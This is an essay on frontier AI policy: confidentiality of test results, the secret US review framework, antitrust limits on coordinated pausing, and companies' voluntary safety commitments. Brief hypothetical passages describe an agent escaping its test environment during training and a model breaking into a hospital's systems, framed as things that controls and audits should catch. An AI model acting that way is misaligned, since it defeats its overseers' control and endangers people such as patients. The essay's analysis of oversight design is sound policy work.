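Suppose a developer writes a report on testing its next model. The report explains how engineers trained the model, contains a working attack on hospital software, gives the model's score on a classified government test, and quotes source code that a bank lent for the tests.

The model's training method, technical details and launch date are trade secrets. Disclosing them would mainly hurt the developer, because a rival could copy the method or bring its own launch forward by a week. The public would lose little at first, though companies might spend less on research if competitors could copy the results immediately.

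Disclosing how to carry out a cyberattack on a hospital would endanger patients who had no say in the matter. That danger fades once hospitals have installed a patch, but a nerve agent recipe stays dangerous because no similar fix can make the human body immune.

If the classified test leaked, the government could no longer rely on its results, because a developer that had seen the questions could train its next model on them. A foreign intelligence service could also use the questions to work out what American officials worry about. The public would be hurt if a dangerous model then passed as safe.

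The bank's source code is customer data. Disclosing it would hurt the bank and its account holders, while the developer would lose little beyond some goodwill. The developer may publish its own training method, but not the bank's code.

The report might also say that the tests took 12 days and that the developer tightened one filter afterwards. Publishing these facts is unlikely to hurt anyone, and outsiders need both to judge whether the review worked.

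### The unpublished framework

The federal review framework is the main American example of a rule withheld in full. The June order classifies the cyber capability test and the threshold for a covered frontier model but, as Axios pointed out, it does not classify the framework that tells developers how to take part. A White House official told Axios that the administration saw no need to publicise a document widely just because it wasn't classified. The White House gave no fuller explanation when the news site Semafor asked. Officials had told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

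Even the invited companies seem to have no copy of the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it at the August meeting, so the companies now rely largely on memory. One source said, in effect, that the text defines a covered model as one that a developer knows it is making.

Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan reported more criticism from people who otherwise agree on little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's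 approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Smaller and open-source developers fear that the framework will favour the companies included in the discussions.

Thierer fears too much regulation and Americans for Responsible Innovation fears too little, but neither can show that the other is wrong because they have no text to read.

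Some of the text may have become public through a lawsuit. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and by mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), an account of those pages, is subtitled "Very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month. By early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No full release has come to light since.

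### The best case for secrecy

A secret cutoff would make it harder for developers to cheat on the test unnoticed, which is a better defence of secrecy than the one the White House gave. Suppose the government's test has 100 hacking tasks, and the rules cover any model that solves 60 or more. If the cutoff were public, a developer whose model solves 63 could train it to fail four of them, and the change would look like random variation. If the cutoff were secret, the developer might have to make the model fail 30 more tasks to feel confident that it was below the cutoff. Officials would then notice that the model writes excellent software but fails at simple attacks.

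Public thresholds encourage developers to stay just below them. California's law on frontier AI covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could avoid it by stopping at 99 per cent of that amount and lose almost nothing.

The content of a test can also reveal what the government knows. If one task is to break into a particular make of router, readers will suspect that the NSA knows a way in. Criminals can also learn from published results which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. This concern may have influenced the pause in CAISI's public reports. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the order to pause came amid growing worry about the use of advanced models in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

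Privacy may also be justified during drafting. A company will describe its security weaknesses more frankly if its comments stay private, and officials can correct a bad clause more easily before they have defended it in public.

These are good reasons to keep the test and the threshold secret, as the White House's June order already does, but much weaker reasons to withhold the framework. Under the order, the framework covers how to ask whether a model qualifies, how to choose trusted partners, and the terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Attackers would gain little from learning that officials must log each use of a model. If a few clauses describe the defences of a particular building, officials could black them out. Officials finished the text in August, so they can no longer justify withholding it on the grounds that it is still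 being drafted.

### What secrecy costs

A company can't follow a rule it hasn't read. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Companies that attended may each remember the rules differently. If officials asked for a version "as close to launch as possible", one developer might submit its model 30 days before launch and another ten days before, each believing it had complied.

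Companies also cannot easily contest a secret rule. The Next Web argues that the classified tests, the undisclosed threshold and the 30-day window together create a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. A developer that thinks officials have misread the definition of a covered model has no text to cite, and outside lawyers and engineers cannot check its argument.

Secrecy also keeps deployers from seeing the rule. Suppose a bank becomes a trusted partner, and the developer says the government requires the developer to record everything the bank's testers do. The bank can't tell whether the government set this requirement or the developer added it for its own convenience. The developer can't quote the clause in the contract either, so the bank's staff may not learn of it until they break it.

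Finally, the public can't tell whether anyone followed the rule. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 a month after officials had finished the framework, and outsiders can't check whether the launch complied with it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, says the public also can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who shaped the framework. Rival developers have little reason to trust a competitor's restraint when they can't tell whether it underwent a review.

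Outside readers might also have found mistakes in the draft. According to Axios, the final framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. OpenAI had admitted its part in one such incident, the Hugging Face attack, on 21 July, 11 days before the framework was due. If the draft had been public, somebody would probably have asked about the omission.

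### Ways to share less than everything

For the framework, the simplest remedy is to publish the rule and keep only the test and the cutoff classified. Similarly, anyone can read US tax law, but the tax service keeps secret the formula that helps it pick returns for audit. Secrecy protects the test questions and makes gaming harder, but developers can still gradually work out the cutoff from the answers they get when they ask whether a model is covered. If there are 100 possible cutoffs and a developer can estimate its own models' scores, each yes or no can halve the range, so seven answers are enough to find the cutoff (2⁷ is 128). Few developers have seven suitable versions to submit, and officials could limit how often a company may ask.

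A developer whose model is over the threshold may need to know why. Officials could brief one of its engineers who has a security clearance, and explain that the model crossed the threshold because of its skill at attacking industrial controls. This would keep the test questions and any intelligence behind them secret. The engineer couldn't then tell her colleagues why she wants a new filter on questions about industrial controls, though they could probably guess from the request. Small companies are less likely to employ anyone with a clearance, and vetting is slow, as Anthropic found with its facility clearance.

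An intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum could remove company names from reports of incidents and near misses, then share the lessons. This would spare the reporting company embarrassment and make it harder for a regulator to act against it. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may still guess which one sent the report. The intermediary could wait until it had three similar reports and combine them, but this would delay the warning. The intermediary would also hold a collection of every member's worst flaws, which would be an attractive target for theft.

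A secured test site can protect both the model and the questions, but who has to trust whom depends on where the computers are. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the government's questions. Running it on government servers gives officials a copy of the parameters, which a bribed employee could steal. The framework's reported rules on storage and logging reduce the risk of theft. Under either arrangement, a tester who later joins a rival will still remember where the model was weak.

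Redacted public reports would help outsiders most. A report could say which model officials tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and what the developer changed as a result, while leaving out working attacks and customers' names. If ten reports include a biology score and the eleventh redacts it, readers will guess why, so officials should leave the same parts out of every report. CAISI could write such reports, but it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and careful redaction would use some of it.

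Nondisclosure terms let the recipient read everything but forbid sharing it. They suit release plans and training methods, because a company hurt by a leak can sue for damages. They protect a nerve agent recipe poorly, because damages would not undo the harm. People also talk despite their promises. Several attendees described the framework to reporters on the day of the August briefing, so the public got fragments it couldn't check, which is arguably worse than getting the full text. A nondisclosure term should always have an exception for warning people in danger. Without one, a tester who found that a model had broken into a hospital's computer systems might need the developer's permission to tell the hospital.

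### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

Companies also withhold information because sharing it could lead to a lawsuit or a fine. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes part of that risk. Riley explains in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the act covers the voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" among companies and with the federal government. An indicator might be a flaw in payment software or an attacker's network address, and a defensive measure might be a filter that blocks the attack.

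Suppose a bank sends the government both the flaw and the address through the channel that the Act prescribes. The Act gives the bank several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue the bank for having shared the information.
- Officials can't release the information under the Freedom of Information Act.
- The bank doesn't lose trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing.
- Regulators can't use the information to take enforcement action over the bank's lawful activities, though they may use it when they write new rules on cyber threats.

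In return, the bank must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The third and fourth protections partly address the worry about Gold Eagle, the Treasury-run clearinghouse for software flaws, but they don't stop a bank's supervisor from asking about the same flaw after learning of it elsewhere.

The Act covers only some of the information AI developers might share. A jailbreak that gets a model to attack a hospital's network probably counts as an indicator because it is a way to attack a computer system, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen probably doesn't. Developers that exchange findings like the pathogen one therefore depend for protection on their own contracts and any promises a particular agency has made them.

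The Act's legal status is precarious. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, and has now lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In September 2026, Congress extended it to 11 December as part of a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). A week before that deadline, talks on another stopgap, to run into late March, were still unfinished, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. That bill could extend the Act again.

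The House of Representatives has passed a longer renewal, through 2035, as part of the annual defence bill, which would also add a definition of AI to the Act. Thirty-five business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill, after a vote to start failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

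Information that companies share before the Act lapses stays protected. If the Act does expire, a bank that finds a flaw on 12 December has good reason to wait for Congress before reporting it, even though it would have had good reason to report the same flaw immediately on 10 December. Attackers could exploit the flaw during that delay, so a string of short extensions is a poor basis for an emergency channel.

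### One rule and its four readers

Suppose developers, deployers and agencies agree that, for the first 60 days, a developer will give a model above the classified cyber threshold only to vetted security teams. A team that uses the model to find a serious flaw must tell the software's maker within three days.

Once a developer has announced a restricted launch, criminals can already guess that the model is above the threshold, so confirming this publicly adds little risk. The public does not need the exact score.

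| | Needs to know | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The full rule; whether its model is above the threshold and the general reason; when the 60 days begin; how to contest the decision | The test questions; the exact cutoff |
| Deployer (for example, a bank's security team) | The full rule; that this model is restricted, and until when; what its staff may do; whom to tell about a flaw | The model's score; the developer's training methods; other customers' names |
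| Agency | The test results with safeguards off; the planned launch date; who has access; serious flaws that affect essential services; breaches of the rule | Customers' routine prompts; training methods that don't affect the test |
| Public | The full rule; which models it covers, once their restricted launch is announced; how long each restriction lasted; how many breaches occurred and what followed | The test questions and cutoff; working attacks; the names of the security teams |

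## Can competing developers agree on limits without breaking competition law?

The 60-day rule would be legally risky if rival developers adopted it together. For two months, none of them would sell its strongest model to ordinary customers, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) treats agreements between rivals to sell less most severely. A developer can adopt the rule alone without this problem. The distinction became publicly disputed in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together.

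### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the subject, explains that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Price fixing, dividing up markets and bare limits on output are illegal *per se*, meaning whatever their effect. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

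Suppose four developers pay a joint laboratory to test their models for hacking skill, and agree that none will launch a model before its tests are finished. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must first show harm to competition, such as three-week launch delays. The developers must then show a benefit to competition, perhaps that banks buy more AI because they trust the tests. They can still lose if a less restrictive arrangement, such as publishing the results and letting each company choose its own launch date, would achieve the same benefit.

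Safety is a difficult defence because an agreement's benefits have to be benefits to competition. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that a defence can't rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Developers can therefore argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, but they will struggle to defend an agreement by arguing that the world is safer when they compete less.

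Exchanging information can also expose rivals to antitrust claims. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, which used their current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas a year earlier, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) points out, so the line between legal and illegal exchanges is uncertain. For AI developers, the sensitive facts would include prices, training budgets and launch dates.

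The EU counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the authorities need not prove any effect. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

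An agreement to hold back technology can break EU competition law even if it never mentions prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The AI problem is similar, although AI developers would say that their limits protect the public, unlike the carmakers' agreement to do less for public health.

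### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

1. **Sharing a vulnerability.** The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that such exchanges cover technical facts such as attack signatures, not prices, output or plans. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings about jailbreaks fit this description, and the 2015 cyber-sharing law adds a statutory exemption for some of them. A developer would lose much of this comfort if it added that it was delaying its launch until March and hoped the others would too.

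2. **A common test method.** Industries write joint standards all the time, but a standard can shut out a competitor. In the 1980s the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic electrical conduit keep its damages against a steel conduit producer. Steel companies had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down the plastic product. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a blog post, raises the same worry about AI, since a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes. The risk is much lower if anyone can use the test and each developer decides what to do about the score.

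3. **A common list of forbidden uses.** Here the risk depends on the entries. A joint ban on helping with nerve agents costs lawful customers almost nothing. A joint ban on using models to build competing AI would protect the companies that wrote it, and one on all military targeting could leave the Pentagon with no supplier. Developers can avoid most of the risk by publishing separate lists, even if the lists turn out to be similar.

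4. **A joint refusal to serve a customer.** This is a boycott, and a good cause rarely excuses one. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and held that it would make no difference if the copying was itself unlawful. A joint ban on a company suspected of copying models through distillation would look uncomfortably similar. It is safer for developers to exchange the evidence, such as network addresses, and for each to decide whether to close the account.

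5. **A joint delay of releases or training.** This comes closest to a bare limit on output, and Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would save an agreement that a court put in that category. They contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint investment in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone slows down.

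The fourth and fifth could change places. Refusing to serve one proven extortionist does less harm than a six-month delay, but boycotting a start-up that competes with its suppliers could do more harm than a one-week delay.

### Coordinated pausing

The best-known plan for a joint delay is older than the 2026 dispute. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers stop certain work when a model turns out to be dangerous. A model that can attack power grids unaided would set off five steps:

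1. Testers evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities and find this one.
2. Its developer pauses the related research and development.
3. The other developers hear of the discovery and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step causes the legal problem, because it has companies stop work even when their own models have not failed a test. Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes these other companies pause. They named antitrust law as a major obstacle.

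| Version | Why the others pause | Likely position in competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Fairly safe if each company really decides alone; risky if they settle it privately first |
| Collective agreement | They promised each other | The riskiest version, since rivals agree to stop work |
| Shared auditor | They agreed to pause if any member's model fails the auditor's tests | Still risky, though the auditor can keep business secrets apart and a fixed trigger makes the pause look less like a cartel |
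| Legal duty | A statute requires it | Little risk in the US or the EU, because the companies are obeying a law |

The voluntary version is also the weakest. In the earlier game with two developers, each wanted assurance that its rival would hold back, and public pressure may not provide enough. The collective agreement provides that assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. The legal duty avoids the conflict with competition law, but it needs a legislature that will act and officials who can tell when a pause should end.

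### Amodei's essay and the replies

Support for a joint slowdown had been growing since early summer. In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent one. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

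Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted development to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop. His first step was for each leading company to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. His third step was an agreement that included authoritarian governments.

The second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, raises the competition law problem. Holland & Knight describes checkpoints at which a model with a certain skill, such as breaking into software unaided, would have to pass safety checks before its developer went further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations",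 as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports, and said officials need not join the talks.

Altman agreed with pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But he wrote that the company did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three needed no waiver to talk. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied, "Dario is right," which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* treats as support without a specific policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly.

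Altman and Amodei disagree less about the law than these remarks suggest. A company can probably already invite an evaluator and talk about safety. Neither Altman nor Lehane said that rivals could, without a waiver, agree to limit training.

The evaluators raise a smaller legal question, because a firm with staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI would learn both companies' launch plans. If it passed them on, it could create the kind of exchange at issue in the casino case. It would be safer for the firm to report publicly whether each company had kept its own safety commitments and leave out the plans. Each company could then check its rival's restraint, the condition for cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model, without making an agreement.

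### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. They say the essay and the public replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself.

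The case looks weak on the public evidence. The essay and the friendly replies to it don't commit anyone to a date or a limit, and Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same federal court, recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that a better search engine would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would need evidence that better models would otherwise have reached them sooner. If the case gets that far, the records of the weeks of talks that Lehane described might contain some.

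Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from meeting about safety. A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against even a lawful meeting if someone could sue over it.

### "Moat-digging"

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected to companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, a combination that he said "sure sounds like moat-digging". In his view, the rules would become barriers to entry that protected the leading companies, and the exemption would let those companies stop competing with one another. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

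Smaller companies share the concern. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the regulation Amodei wants, and that open-weight models may be the greatest long-term threat to those companies. A joint standard that required continuous monitoring of users would exclude open-weight developers, however safe their models were, because they can't see what people do with a downloaded model.

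The worry is strongest about rules that bind newcomers. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller rivals would have time to catch up, so the leaders would want the rules to cover them too. From outside, this looks much the same whether the motive is safety or profit. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's answer is a size threshold. Its proposed framework would cover only developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. This would protect start-ups from the direct cost of the rules, but it doesn't address the fear open-weight companies described to Nolan that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

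### Four ways to make cooperation safer

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a review letter | The agencies explain what they would not challenge | Private plaintiffs can still sue | Justice Department considering guidance; none announced |
| Exemption by statute | Protection from private suits too | Congress may draw it too widely, and it is hard to repeal | Proposed; none enacted |
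| Standards body open to all | Newcomers can take part; some legal protection exists already | Suits test methods, not a slowdown | Available now |
| Government as convener | Officials can hear what rivals say to each other | Their presence alone gives no immunity | Amodei asked for a waiver; none announced |

Competitors have had less guidance on cooperation since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines. Those guidelines had treated most collaborations with up to 20 per cent of a market as safe. Ferguson, though wary of an exemption, has criticised the withdrawal for leaving businesses "in the dark". The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by August, according to AI Central. One think tank suggested a limit of 25 per cent for joint research, which would still do little for companies that together hold most of the market.

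A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter saying whether the department would sue. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who was running the department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Asking for a letter would suit the first three agreements in the ranking, because companies can describe them precisely.

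Most of the unnamed specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted this sort of guidance rather than a formal exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not publish a count of their answers. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

An exemption from competition law came closest to passing in the annual defence bill. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in 2026, but it seems to have been dropped in negotiations. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) calls the request broad, whereas Amodei had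 asked for a narrow waiver. The scope matters because an exemption for discussing dangerous capabilities would not protect an agreement to stop training.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures and standards bodies some protection. It guarantees that their conduct will be judged under the rule of reason and, if they notify the antitrust agencies, limits damages to the actual loss. For standards bodies, however, the protection covers the organisation and not the companies that take part. The Act would be useful for developing a common hacking test but would offer little help with agreeing to a pause.

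A government convener needs legal authority to protect competitors that coordinate. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the oil companies' argument that officials had known of their price scheme and tolerated it. By the same reasoning, the White House Accord gives its signatories no general permission to coordinate. The Defense Production Act does let the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure, and gives companies an antitrust defence for what they do under those agreements. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The Act might cover a short delay while utilities repair their systems, but probably not an open-ended limit on AI progress.

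For a longer slowdown, a statute that binds each developer directly seems better than letting rivals agree among themselves. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. That could stop one dangerous model, but it would not limit the pace of development across the industry.

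## What makes anyone keep rules that are voluntary?

Congress has not limited the pace of AI development or required developers to be audited, so the main American rule that the leading developers share is the White House Accord. A company that breaks it pays no fine. Companies sometimes keep such promises, because breaking one can lose them customers or lead to lawsuits. Developers have made similar promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked how well the companies kept them.

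### The Accord and its dates

The Accord is one page long. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which share safety information with most of these companies through the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of "controls and audits":

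1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
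4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

If an agent escapes from its test environment during training, the controls should raise an alarm. If the alarm comes four hours late, the internal team should find out why and fix the alarm, the auditor should test the fix, and the directors should ask questions if it still doesn't work in spring. Because the controls apply during training, the Accord, unlike the June order, covers models that a developer never releases.

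The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. It sets no penalties and doesn't say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he set up a new body the following week. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), which calls this body the administration's Super Intelligence task force, reports that it met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates.

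| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team; hired the outside auditor; announced a plan for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for its controls; held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The White House's wording is firmer on some items than on others. CNA reports that the companies "committed" to having the minimum standards, but only that each "will aim" to have its board committee meet. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a passage of the statement in which they promised "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with a document that schedules the controls for 2028.

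The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire an auditor a month before they must have standards for it to audit. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be partly checking its own work. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, or even to name the auditor.

### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments on testing, information sharing and protecting models from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had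 published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft, and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, which they earned through their agreements with the body that became CAISI.

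A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Some high scores mean little too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but several of them don't make models that produce either. The White House had created no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders had to reconstruct the companies' conduct from blog posts and model documentation.

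The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the second, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. After the 2024 election brought a change of government, FedScoop asked all 16 companies for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

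The next round came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy AI systems if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks, and to publish policies explaining how they would judge this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four companies that joined later and 12 that have published a policy. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 had missed at least one part of the commitment, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

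Many of the published policies don't commit companies to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and the median was 18. The standard is deliberately high, since those industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could do much better by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

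Three of the criteria closely match layers of the Accord. These are the scores of five signatories, in per cent:

| | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board committee on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 10 | 10 or less |
| Meta | 0 | 10 | 10 or less |
| OpenAI | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| xAI | 10 | 10 | 10 or less |

On paper, then, the Accord requires little of OpenAI's board but a good deal of Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic scored high for outside audit, but its policy required the yearly review to check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made the models safe. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Unless that changes, a signatory could hire an auditor by 31 December and suppress the first bad report in spring.

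These scores rate documents, and a developer's conduct can be worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the model documentation its policy led readers to expect. An earlier draft of that policy set specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model.

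### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments are weak because companies define the risks, choose the tests and revise the terms by themselves. Anthropic, the company with the highest score, made the most important revision so far. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

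Anthropic's main reason was that the world would not be safer if only the most careful developer paused. The least careful ones would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence over research and policy. The company also said that the tests for dangerous capabilities were less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

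The first reason has some merit, because in the earlier game with two developers, one that keeps a burdensome rule when the other does not gets the worst result. A company that knows it would not keep a pledge does better to say so than to let others rely on it, and Anthropic at least explained the change in public. But the new condition removes the pledge in a close race, which is when rivals most need to know that somebody will hold back. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and others made in Seoul, which did not depend on any company having a lead.

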